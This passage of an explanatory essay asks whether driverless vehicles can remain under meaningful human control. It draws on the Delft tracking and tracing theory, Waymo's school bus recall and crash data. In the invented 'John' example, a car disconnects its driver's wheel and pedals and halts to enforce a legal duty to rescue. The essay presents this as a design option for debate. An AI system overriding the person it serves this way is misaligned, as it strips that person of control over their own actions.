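# Whether fully automated road vehicles can remain under meaningful human control, and on what conditions

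## The question and what full automation means

A driverless vehicle is a road vehicle driven entirely by software, which steers, brakes, monitors the traffic and decides when to overtake. No person, on board or elsewhere, has the job of driving, supervising continuously, or taking over when something goes wrong. With an ordinary car, it is usually easy to say who controls it and who is responsible for what it does, because the driver does the first and bears the second. Without a driver, it is an open question whether the vehicle's behaviour can still respond to human reasons and whether a person can still be responsible for it.

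"Meaningful human control" is the usual name for a relation between people and a machine that secures both of those things. The best-developed case that driverless vehicles can be under such control comes from philosophers and traffic engineers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, whose definition of control does not require anyone to be steering. Their case uses some terms from engineering and traffic psychology.

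### Levels of driving automation

Engineers grade driving automation from 0 to 5 on a scale published by SAE International, a global association of engineers. The current version is *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

| Level | SAE's name | What the system does | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | At most warns, or steps in for a moment | Drive |
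| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers, or controls speed | Do the rest of the driving and supervise |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road and supervise |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Performs the whole driving task, within limits | Take over on request |
| 4 | High driving automation | Performs the whole driving task, within limits, and stops safely by itself if it cannot go on | Nothing |
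| 5 | Full driving automation | The same, without those limits | Nothing |

From level 3 upwards, the hardware and software together make up an automated driving system, which performs the whole driving task while it is engaged. For questions of control, the important division is between levels 3 and 4. When a level 3 system meets a situation it cannot handle, it alerts a person to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds, after which that person has to drive or stop the car. A level 4 system must be able to reach what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition without a person's help. This is a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot safely continue. In one of the SAE standard's examples, a vehicle in a city centre develops a fault, switches on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and summons help. The makers of a level 4 vehicle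 need not let a passenger take over, and may deliberately prevent it to reduce the risk of a crash.

The limits in the table are the system's operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its makers designed it for. *Automated Vehicles*, a white paper by Calvert, Johnsen and George from Delft and the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, gives the example of a car whose sensors work poorly in low light. Its makers can write "only in sufficient daylight" into the domain, and the law can forbid using the system outside it.

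SAE reserves the word "full" for level 5, which differs from level 4 in not being limited to an operational design domain. But a level 4 vehicle inside its domain also has no driver, and nobody on standby to take over. For questions of control, full automation therefore covers both levels. The term applies to a feature in use, since one car may offer level 2 on the motorway and level 4 in a car park.

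Driverless vehicles of this kind are already ordinary in some cities. Waymo, a sister company of Google, had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026 and was adding about 50 million a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Its September launch in Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought it to 14 cities, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). By December it had 15 markets, and UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports more than 500,000 paid rides a week earlier in the year, up from about 50,000 in May 2024. Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) cites state regulator data showing 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September 2026. The largest Chinese operator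 is Baidu's Apollo Go, whose competitors include WeRide and Pony.ai, according to The Straits Times' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. Baidu (2026) reports a presence in 30 cities. Some of these, such as London, have only tests, but its fully driverless rides in Shenzhen grew by about 170% in a single quarter, and it runs a driverless commercial service in Dubai.

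### Where the people are

Writers on automation often sort people by their place relative to a "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting that keeps a machine going. A person in the loop acts: the machine does its work through her or waits for her decision. A person on the loop supervises and can step in. Everyone else is outside it, including those who design the vehicle, regulate it or merely ride in it. The driver of a level 2 car sits on the loop for steering and speed and in it for much of the rest. Under full automation there is nobody in either place. (Companies do employ remote staff who can advise a stuck vehicle, and whether that puts them back in the loop is disputed.)

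Full automation still leaves many people outside the vehicle with work to do. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, argue that automation redistributes the demands on people without removing them, because people still have to design and regulate the vehicles and share the road with them. According to SAE International, running a fleet includes checking that each vehicle is ready, engaging its driving system before it goes out, repairing it, and answering to the police for it while it is in use.

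Such people can change how a vehicle behaves without touching it. On 5 November 2026 three driverless Waymo cars entered a construction zone in California, and the next day another tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo suspended paid freeway rides in every market that had them. *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), a report in the Bulgarian newspaper СЕГА, quotes the department's spokesman, who cited the danger of cars repeatedly driving into areas with workers and equipment. Officials had a reason to change how the whole fleet drove, and it changed without anyone braking or steering. This control was slow, however, as the spokesman also mentioned similar incidents on 18 May, almost six months earlier.

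### What a passenger still controls

SAE International lists "control" on its own as a deprecated term, along with "autonomous" and "self-driving", and the word covers several different things. The traffic psychologist John Michon distinguished three of them in 1985. Strategic control is deciding whether to travel, where to go and which route to take. Tactical control is choosing manoeuvres, such as overtaking or merging. Operational control is the steering, braking and accelerating that carry out a manoeuvre. Each level constrains the one below it.

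SAE's definition of the driving task follows the same division. It includes the operational and tactical functions but excludes the strategic ones, so a system that performs the whole task has taken over two of Michon's three levels. The passenger keeps all or part of the third, choosing the destination, though the fleet operator may well choose the route. Often there is no passenger to plan anything. Hubbard estimates that nearly half the miles Waymo drives in California are empty.

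Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, read Michon's scheme as the classic engineering view, on which an agent controls a vehicle to the extent that it responds to that agent's plans, manoeuvres or operations. By that measure, a passenger who types in an address has strategic control of the taxi. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think this standard is too weak. The vehicle carries out her plan through processes that she neither understands nor controls, so it may not do what she wants. The definition also applies to machines. Software whose commands move the steering has operational control just as a driver does, yet only a human can be responsible for what follows.

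Neither end of Michon's scale gives a useful test of human control. Requiring a person to operate the vehicle rules out every driverless vehicle by definition. If choosing the destination is enough, then any taxi that reaches the right address was under control, even if it ran over a cyclist on the way.

### From weapons to road traffic

The idea of a more demanding kind of control came from arguments about war. In 2011 Britain's Ministry of Defence wrote that an unmanned aircraft could lawfully fire based on its own sensors, without recourse to any human authority, provided its control system properly assessed the legal principles. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaigning group Article 36, replied that somebody always sets some parameters of a mission and that this is clearly not enough. It called for meaningful human control over every individual attack. Under its proposal,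 the operator and planners must have adequate information about the target and its surroundings, a human operator must start the attack by a positive action, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

The phrase "meaningful human control" spread before it was clearly defined. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noted that people had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks", so the phrase could refer to a weapon, some of its functions or a single strike. In 2015 an open letter from scientists and entrepreneurs called for a ban on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control. (Calvert and colleagues date the concept from that year, but it dates from 2013.) Designers and policy-makers still had no detailed theory of what the phrase meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to provide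 one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, drawing on the philosophy of free will and moral responsibility. Near the end of the paper they discussed automated driving as a first civilian case, reasoning that transport accidents can affect people's lives as much as military operations do.

In a larger project at Delft from 2017 to 2021, engineers, philosophers and psychologists worked out what the theory would require of road traffic. Santoni de Sio and colleagues, summarising the results, describe meaningful human control as a "control philosophy" and hold that it can exist even where no human operator has any operational control. They contrast this with the usual view in the weapons debate and in the road traffic conventions of 1949 and 1968, which is that control means one operator can directly steer the device.

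The Delft version of meaningful human control, applied to cars, drops the positive human action that Article 36 demanded for weapons. A campaigner could fairly complain that it keeps the name without the most important part. The demand was dropped because an attack is a single event that somebody can authorise or refuse, while a drive across town consists of thousands of small adjustments, and a person who had to approve each one would be driving the car.

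In 2022 the Delft team expected the next 10 to 15 years to bring cars that people can drive or hand over to the machine, and pods that humans monitor continuously. The team mentioned other combinations only in passing and was not thinking mainly of today's driverless taxis. Much of its detailed work therefore concerns drivers' training, their attention and the warnings on their dashboards, so vehicles with no driver are a harder test of the theory.

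### An argument in four premises

The argument below is reconstructed from two papers, one by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven and the other by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio. Neither paper presents its case for driverless vehicles as a numbered argument, and the second is officially about cars that still have a driver.

1. Control over a vehicle, in the sense that matters morally, consists in the vehicle's following the relevant human reasons. It does not consist in someone's operating it.
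2. Those reasons may belong to people other than an occupant, such as designers, legislators or the public.
3. People can build a driverless vehicle, and the roads and rules around it, so that it follows those reasons well enough.
4. Some person can understand what the vehicle is able to do and can answer for its effects.

Therefore full automation can keep meaningful human control, wherever people have made premises 3 and 4 true.

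A "reason" here is any consideration for or against an action, from an intention to brake to a traffic law or a social value. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven introduce two necessary conditions of meaningful human control. Tracking requires that the system follow such reasons, and tracing requires that there be a person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it. Meeting both conditions shows that a vehicle is under meaningful human control only if they are also jointly sufficient. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write as though they are, but a critic who thinks control also requires something else, such as direct human action at the decisive moment, will dispute that assumption.

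The first premise matters most. Its support comes partly from cases in which a person is in the loop but lacks control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an operator whose whole task is to push a button by reflex when a light goes on. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, in which a level 2 car drove into a lorry that its sensors had failed to recognise. The driver was in control in the thin sense that the brakes worked and the car would have slowed had he pressed them. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car could not act on that intention because it neither recognised the lorry nor detected that he was not going to react. Such cases show that operating a machine, or being able to, is not enough for control. They leave open whether it is necessary, so Article 36 could accept all of them and still require a human operator. Showing that operation is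 unnecessary requires a positive theory of control, which Santoni de Sio and his colleagues borrow from work on moral responsibility.

The second premise extends the argument to vehicles with nobody inside. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human, and they count a system as controlled even if it does not always follow its operator, as long as it sufficiently follows other relevant people in the chain of design and use. A taxi that keeps to the speed limit when its passenger asks it to hurry is then under human control, but not under the passenger's control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that reasonable people will disagree about whose reasons count.

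The argument moves from concepts to engineering with the third premise. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio claim that more automation can mean more human control. In their Tesla case, a more capable car would have detected that the driver was unresponsive, slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane, as he wanted but was failing to do himself. Changing the surroundings can also help. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a vehicle unable to deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists might stay under control in lanes separated from them. They leave what counts as "well enough" to be judged for each purpose.

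The fourth premise requires only one suitable person, but it can still fail if the engineers who know a system's limits do not feel answerable for its use, while the people who do feel answerable overestimate what the system can do. A harm may then occur for which it seems someone should bear responsibility, but nobody properly can. This is known as a responsibility gap.

The conclusion is about human control, not whether driverless vehicles are safe or good. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out, a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends. A very efficient system can also lack such control. According to company figures reported in El Español, Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas. This is strong evidence that the cars serve one important human reason, avoiding injuries, but it cannot show whether they respond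 to other human reasons or who is responsible for the remaining crashes.

The conclusion also does not hold for driverless vehicles as a class. The first two premises are claims about what control is, so no crash record could refute them. The third and fourth can hold for one company but not another, or for a car on city streets but not on a freeway with roadworks.

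## Control as responsiveness to human reasons

The idea that control consists in following reasons comes from the debate over free will, in which philosophers ask what kind of control over an action makes a person responsible for it. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave an influential answer in 1998, which the first premise of the Delft argument extends to machines.

### From guidance control to tracking

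Fischer and Ravizza call the control that responsibility requires "guidance control". As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain it, guidance control depends on the mechanism, or decision process, that led to an action. This mechanism must be moderately responsive to reasons. Given a strong reason to act, or not to act, the person would recognise it and behave accordingly in a fairly broad range of circumstances. The mechanism must also be the person's own, so that she sees that her decisions affect the world and that other people may fairly praise or blame her for the effects.

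A man with agoraphobia sees somebody in the street who needs help. He agrees that he ought to go out, but he stays inside. Nobody is restraining him and the cause is in his own mind, but he lacks guidance control because the phobia would keep him indoors even if he had an excellent reason to leave. A brainwashed person may respond very well to reasons, but he also lacks guidance control because the reasons are somebody else's. The Delft account turns responsiveness into its tracking condition and ownership into its tracing condition.

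Whether a mechanism responds to reasons depends on what it would do if the reasons were different. Fischer and Ravizza do not require that the person could have brought about those other circumstances. Imagining them only helps to identify a disposition the mechanism already has. This makes the theory fairly easy to apply to software, because software also has dispositions and engineers can test them.

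Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also chose this theory because Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, who hold that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes. A compatibilist can accept that people may keep control when a machine makes a decision, whereas someone who thinks responsibility needs a special human power to escape causes might conclude that they lose it. The premise therefore rests on a widely held but disputed philosophical position.

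Fischer and Ravizza wrote about an individual's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this account to cars by treating the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act. They draw on philosophers who argue that human decision-making extends beyond the brain into tools and surroundings. The mechanism then includes engineers, software and operators, and their combined behaviour has to vary with human reasons.

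They take the exact meaning of "vary with" from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick was dealing with beliefs that are true and justified but still not knowledge. Imagine a viewer who leaves the room during a Wimbledon final that Federer is about to win against Nadal. Rain stops play, and the BBC fills the gap with last year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. The viewer returns, sees Federer serving for the match, concludes that he is this year's champion and switches off. Play resumes and Federer does win. Her belief is true and she had good grounds for it, but she would have believed the same if he had lost. On Nozick's account, a person knows that something is the case when:

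1. it is true;
2. she believes it;
3. if it were not true, she would not believe it;
4. if it were true, she would believe it.

The last two are subjunctive conditionals, which concern what would happen in circumstances that may never arise. In elementary logic, an "if–then" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false. A car that never meets a school bus would therefore satisfy "if there is a school bus, the car stops" even if it could not detect one. The subjunctive version is true only if the car would stop if it met one.

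### Right answers from the wrong property

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the difference with an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It sorted new photographs correctly, but it was responding to snow in the background, because most of the wolf pictures had snow and the husky pictures did not. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. Its accuracy could not reveal this as long as wolves appeared in snow and huskies on grass. To track the animal, the classifier would have to label both species correctly against many different backgrounds.

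Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition for control requires a system to respond both to the relevant facts and to the human reasons that depend on them. A system fails this condition if it detects children at a military target and attacks anyway, because it does not respond to the reason for holding fire. It also fails if it is designed to hold fire when children are present but cannot detect them.

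Put formally, a system tracks a human reason when three things hold over a wide enough range of circumstances:

- it would register the facts on which the reason depends if they obtained, and would not register them if they did not;
- given those facts, it would do what the reason calls for;
- if the people concerned had different reasons, it would behave differently.

The published condition adds that the system must be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive, so someone has to be able to show that these conditionals are true. Deciding which reasons are "relevant", as the condition also requires, takes a moral judgement. For automated driving, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say the vehicle should always be able to comply with all the traffic rules, and sometimes with some of the unwritten conventions.

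### The stopped school bus

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped, because children may be crossing. For a driverless car, tracking that reason means that:

1. if a school bus ahead had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, the system would register this;
2. if no bus did, the system would not register one;
3. if a bus were signalling, the car would stop and remain stopped until the signals ended, even if it had some lesser reason to move;
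4. if the reasons behind the rule changed, so would the behaviour. If legislators exempted traffic on the far side of a divided road, for example, cars there would drive on.

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars were stopping for school buses and then setting off too early. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Waymo had designed its software to avoid obstructing "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. While a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could calculate that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move it to clear the road.

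Making way for a bus is a good human reason to move, but the software acted on it when a weightier reason should have taken priority. Waymo responded by changing the software so that it no longer prioritised clearing the way over staying put for a signalling bus.

According to the filing, the feature for making way was already in the software but did not cause this behaviour until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' movements. The older software would presumably also have driven on whenever it calculated that the car was blocking a bus. As with the wolf classifier, a count of successful stops before August could not have revealed the faulty ranking.

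Waymo dated the first known case to 22 September 2025 and finished updating its cars on 17 November. The recall, filed in December, covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations for the behaviour and no collisions. In a letter described by The Robot Report, the Austin school district, whose buses carry cameras, counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, one of them while a student was still in the road. Five came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that the count was 23 in Austin and nine in Atlanta by late January 2026.

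In a different kind of failure, an empty Waymo car drove past a school bus's extended stop arms in Austin on 12 January 2026. According to federal accident investigators' preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. The software had stopped the car correctly, and the false information came from a person. Under the Delft definition this still counts as a failure of tracking, because the assistant belongs to the system whose behaviour has to follow the reasons.

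NHTSA announced in November 2026 that it had opened a recall query, a review of whether the earlier remedy worked, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said most of the incidents occurred after Waymo had reported the fix complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The local counts from January do not show this pattern, because Austin had recorded 19 of its 23 cases by late November 2025. Either many more incidents followed, or NHTSA counted cases that the district had not. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA has yet to establish whether the remedy was inadequate or what caused the later incidents. The accident investigators' inquiry, which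 began in January 2026, was expected to take 12 to 14 months.

The cars clearly failed the standard that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set, which is always complying with all the traffic rules. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio treat tracking as a matter of degree, which fits the case better. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, so they presumably followed this reason most of the time. But they did not follow it verifiably, because they went on passing buses after Waymo had validated and released its update.

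### Safe on average

Over the same period, Waymo's cars had far fewer crashes than human drivers. Waymo's latest comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. It compares the company's crashes, regardless of fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The intervals below are approximate because they are calculated from the number of Waymo crashes and treat the human rate as exact.

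| Crashes involving | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% | 77–85% |

The comparison is the company's own, and it has to adjust for injury crashes that human drivers never report to the police. Outside researchers have reached a similar result. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a research institute funded by American insurers, found 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind people would normally report to the police. The reduction for injury crashes was 81%, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). The study covered about 50 million driverless miles, and its results ranged from 76% fewer crashes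 in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small (ConsumerAffairs, 2026).

Waymo's crash record is evidence that its cars track one human reason, avoiding injuries. The cars had seven injury crashes with pedestrians where human drivers would have had about 93, and the benefit is spread across different situations. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier peer-reviewed study covering 56.7 million miles, found no statistically significant increase in any of 11 types of crash. Luck or one narrow skill would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

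But crash rates don't capture the illegal school bus passes, though the law prohibited them and both parents and Waymo's engineers wanted the cars to stop. Waymo reported no collisions in the cases known by January 2026, so none of those passes raised its crash rate. In Austin, where the school district's cameras kept recording violations, Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark.

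Human drivers also ignore stop arms. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes a statement in which Waymo's chief safety officer referred to more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in the Austin district and expressed confidence that the company's cars do better. They may do better per encounter, but a fair comparison would need the number of buses each group met. Even a favourable result would leave open whether Waymo's cars remained stopped because of the children or, as in the older software, because nothing had yet triggered a rule to proceed.

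A collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 raises a similar question about caution. A Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near her school, causing minor injuries. According to Waymo, the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, while the company's model estimates that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. This comparison covers only reactions after the child became visible. Blad reports that NHTSA is also investigating how the car was meant to behave around schools at drop-off time. People have a reason to drive slowly past parked cars outside a school before any child appears, and a fast reaction afterwards does not show that a vehicle responds to that reason.

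### Operating a vehicle and using it for good

Tracking also differs from operational control. The man with agoraphobia has complete operational control over his legs. The assistant in Michigan could not steer the car in Austin, but a single word from Michigan determined whether it stayed or went. In neither case does the behaviour vary with good reasons.

Tracking also does not guarantee that a vehicle serves a good purpose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that an autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway, to gain an advantage. The weapon does what the commander wants, so they count it as under control and hold the commander culpable. The road equivalent would be a fleet owner who tells the engineers to let the taxis slip past school buses to save time. Those taxis would behave worse than Waymo's, but somebody who could be blamed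 would have decided on their behaviour, whereas nobody at Waymo had decided that its cars should do what they did.

The theory does not fully resolve which reasons count as relevant. The formal condition asks for responsiveness to the *relevant moral* reasons, and a desire to break the law hardly seems to qualify. If "relevant" means morally justified, the commander's weapon fails the condition, and control then requires good conduct. If it means only the reasons of whoever is in charge, the condition loses much of its moral content. The second reading fits the example better and preserves an important distinction between wrongdoing and loss of control. It also makes it more urgent to decide whose reasons a vehicle should follow when people want different things.

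### Why more automation can mean more control

The conditionals show what was missing in the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, when the driver had working brakes but did not use them. The car's driving system mistook a large white lorry for part of the sky, so the conditional "if there were a lorry, the car would register it" was false.

Such a gap can be closed by making drivers watch the road more carefully or by improving the car. The second option is why Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think people can have more control while driving less. On this view, automation adds control when it makes more of the relevant conditionals true, or makes them true in more circumstances. An extra chance for a human to intervene adds less control if the human is unlikely to take it.

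More sophisticated software does not always follow human reasons better. Waymo's August 2025 release changed how its cars predicted the intentions of others, and the cars then began to drive past stopped school buses. Waymo had not changed the cars' SAE level or removed any human oversight, but the cars followed one human reason less well than before the release.

### Whether "control" is still the right word

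Someone could accept all this and still object to the word "control". Control ordinarily involves someone doing something, such as deciding, directing or stepping in. If a taxi stops for a school bus because legislators passed a law years ago, it seems odd to say that those legislators are controlling the taxi. Perhaps tracking only means that a machine behaves well, and "control" is the Delft theorists' more reassuring word for it. Like Article 36, Peter Asaro and other critics of autonomous weapons want a human operator to start each attack by a "near-time decision".

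Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that control does not require a person to be close to the effect in space or time. They draw on Roorda's argument that commanders can control a weapon by following proper procedures when deciding where to deploy it, even if nobody takes part in the attack itself. They add that Roorda assumed too quickly that existing procedures would be enough. Everyday speech supports their main point. A city controls its traffic with lights that nobody operates by hand, and people would say it had lost control if the lights stopped responding to the timings officials set.

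That is a good answer to the demand for a near-time decision, but it does not show that tracking alone is control. A kind neighbour might mow your lawn whenever you have reason to want it mown and leave it alone otherwise. Her behaviour reliably tracks your reasons, yet you do not control her, because you could do nothing if she lost interest. The city, unlike you, has the power to restore the connection when it fails. The Delft account includes some of this power through tracing, which is supposed to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent unwanted outcomes. So the objection fails against tracking and tracing together, as long as the people who satisfy tracing can change the vehicle's behaviour. It succeeds against the first premise read by itself. That premise should say that control consists both in the vehicle following human reasons and in people's power to correct it when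 it does not.

### Machines that do not understand reasons

A more basic worry is that software cannot recognise reasons. A driver who stops for a school bus understands that a child might run out and that a child's death would be terrible, whereas the software classifies an object as a stop arm and applies a rule. Fischer and Ravizza's theory concerned agents who recognise reasons, and a system that merely changes its output when its input changes may seem nothing like them.

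The Delft reply is that the vehicle itself does not have to recognise human reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio define a driving system broadly enough to include the people, the roads, and the legal and political institutions around the car. Traffic lights and traffic rules reflect the intentions of officials and legislators, so a car that responds to a red light responds indirectly to human reasons. Legislators understood why children need protection, and engineers are supposed to translate that understanding into the car's behaviour. That behaviour only has to vary with the relevant reasons, much as a thermometer's reading varies with the temperature.

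This answers the objection as stated, because it explains how behaviour can respond to reasons that the machine does not understand. But if the system includes people, almost any failure looks like responsiveness once somebody corrects it. In the autumn of 2025 the wider system did respond to the problem with school buses. The district's cameras recorded violations, a regulator opened an investigation, and Waymo's engineers found the cause and changed the software. This took eight weeks from the first known case to the end of the update, which is too slow to protect a child who crosses the road in a few seconds.

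The reply therefore needs a time limit. If a reason requires action within seconds, the part of the system on the spot has to act on it in that time. Slower corrections by regulators or engineers cannot make up for a failure to do so, though they can make the next failure less likely. Adding a human on the spot does not guarantee success either. The assistant who answered "No" in January could presumably understand why cars stop for school buses, but had the facts wrong.

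### Reasons fixed in advance

Even if engineers have identified the right reasons and the car follows them promptly, they will have ranked those reasons months before the trip. A person with guidance control can notice that a new situation changes what her reasons require. A driver who normally makes way for buses would see at once that a bus with its stop arm out calls for a different response, even if nobody had told her which rule comes first. A car with a fixed ranking applies it even in circumstances its designers never considered, with no one there to reconsider it.

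Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cannot dismiss this problem, because their own condition similarly requires the system to accommodate changes in the world that give the responsible people new reasons. They can offer ways to make the problem rarer. Engineers can revise the software after a surprise. A car can ask a remote assistant, or stop, when its software cannot classify a situation. People can also keep the car out of situations it handles badly, for example by giving it separate lanes.

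The Austin school district proposed a remedy of that last kind when it asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when students were travelling by bus. Topka, the head of NHTSA's office of defects investigation, wrote to ask whether the company had done so or planned to. According to CBS News, a district spokesperson said that Waymo had refused. Waymo would have lost some rides, but the measure would have protected the children even if no one yet understood the software fault.

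These measures answer the objection only in part. They work when someone foresaw the situation or when the system can detect that it cannot handle it. In the autumn cases, Waymo's software did not detect a problem. It calculated that the car was in the way and moved it, so nothing triggered a stop or a request for help. A fixed ranking that gives a wrong answer with high confidence is harder to guard against than one that gives no answer, and the Delft theory does not remove that risk.

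Meaningful human control does not require a human driver. Five other vehicles passed the same Austin bus on 12 January, and if people were driving them, their ability to reconsider did not protect the children. Human drivers often fail to act on reasons they can understand. Still, the ability to reconsider is part of what makes them responsible, and a driverless car lacks it. The car can respond to human reasons, but only in situations that people have anticipated and tested, and in which they can still correct its behaviour.

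## Whose reasons a driverless vehicle should follow

A driverless taxi often has to choose whose reasons to follow. Its passenger may be in a hurry while a pedestrian crosses slowly, and legislators have made rules for both. The second premise of the Delft argument allows a vehicle to follow the reasons of any of these people, but it does not specify which reason should take priority when two conflict.

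### The proximity scale

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio order reasons on a proximity scale, according to how closely they bear on a vehicle's behaviour. The scale runs from proximal reasons, such as an intention to brake now, to distal ones, such as a traffic law or the value a society places on life. It draws on the philosophy of action, which studies how reasons explain what people do.

Elizabeth Anscombe argued in 1957 that intentions can stand at different distances from an action. A man opens a door intentionally, he enters the flat with the further intention of stealing, and earlier that day he may have intended to steal without yet doing anything about it. She held that making sense of behaviour through intentions is separate from finding its physical causes. This helps the Delft account, because a legislator's reason can make sense of a car's stopping even though the legislator had no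 direct part in moving the brakes. Michael Bratman added that intentions about the future usually belong to larger plans, which resist revision and help people coordinate. Joseph Raz counted rules and norms as reasons too, since they structure people's more immediate intentions much as plans do.

A reason's place on the scale depends on time and complexity. Distal reasons usually lie further from the behaviour in time, and they contain simpler reasons as parts. For example, going home consists of taking certain roads, which consists of making certain turns. Only the relative order of reasons matters. If somebody on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars away from a crater, the signal takes about 14 minutes to arrive, but the intention to steer is still the most proximal reason for how the wheels move.

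For a driverless taxi, the scale might run as follows, from most proximal to most distal. It adds the fleet operator to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's version.

| Whose reason | Example |
|---|---|
| Passenger | To get out here, now |
| Other road user | To cross before the taxi arrives |
| Passenger | To be home by six |
| Fleet operator | To keep its taxis away from a stadium tonight |
| Designer | To leave cyclists plenty of room |
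| Road authority | To slow traffic on this street |
| Legislator | To make drivers give way at crossings |
| Society as a whole | To protect life |

The passenger appears twice because the scale ranks reasons, and one person can have reasons at several distances. Designers' reasons spread even more widely. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts about what a vehicle should consider when planning a manoeuvre. They sorted the answers into 13 kinds of reason, from obeying the law to passengers' comfort, and found designers involved at every level from social values down to monitoring the road.

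### Two rules for conflicting reasons

Once reasons have an order, software could in principle use it to settle conflicts. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer a simple procedure as an example:

1. Respond to a proximal reason if and only if it does not conflict with a more distal reason.
2. Respond to the most proximal reason that rule 1 allows.

Under Rule 1, laws and values can block a person's wishes. Rule 2 leaves people free within those limits, because the vehicle acts on the most specific wish that doesn't conflict with a more distal reason.

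Two invented drivers illustrate this. The first, Lucy, distrusts technology and drives herself home through thick fog, unaware of a wrecked car in her lane. Her car beeps, cuts the engine and swerves gently round the wreck, and she then pulls over to see what has happened. Her intention to drive straight on conflicts with her longer-term plan to get home safely, so the car follows the plan.

John reaches the same spot with his autopilot on. He knows he ought to help but does not feel like it. When the car begins to pull over, he grabs the wheel and accelerates. The car disconnects the wheel and pedals, stops with its hazard lights on and calls the emergency services, while a recorded voice orders him to put on his safety vest and help. John's plan to go home conflicts with an even more distal reason, the legal duty to rescue.

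Lucy would probably be grateful, because her car overruled what she was doing for the sake of something she wanted more. John's car overruled him for the sake of other people, so it needs a different defence: that the law had the authority to overrule him. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say they are not necessarily campaigning for cars like John's. They say their procedure favours safety and public rules over individual freedom, and accept that another policy could put some proximal reasons first.

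### A passenger who wants to get out

A new example, which does not come from the Delft papers, brings out what the procedure can and cannot settle. A passenger in a driverless taxi suddenly wants to get out. The law forbids stopping on that stretch of road, a cyclist is riding close behind, and a firefighter is waving the taxi on to keep the street clear. From most proximal to most distal, the reasons are:

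- the passenger's wish to stop at once;
- the cyclist's intention to ride on without hitting the taxi;
- the firefighter's plan to keep the street clear;
- the ban on stopping;
- the value of protecting life.

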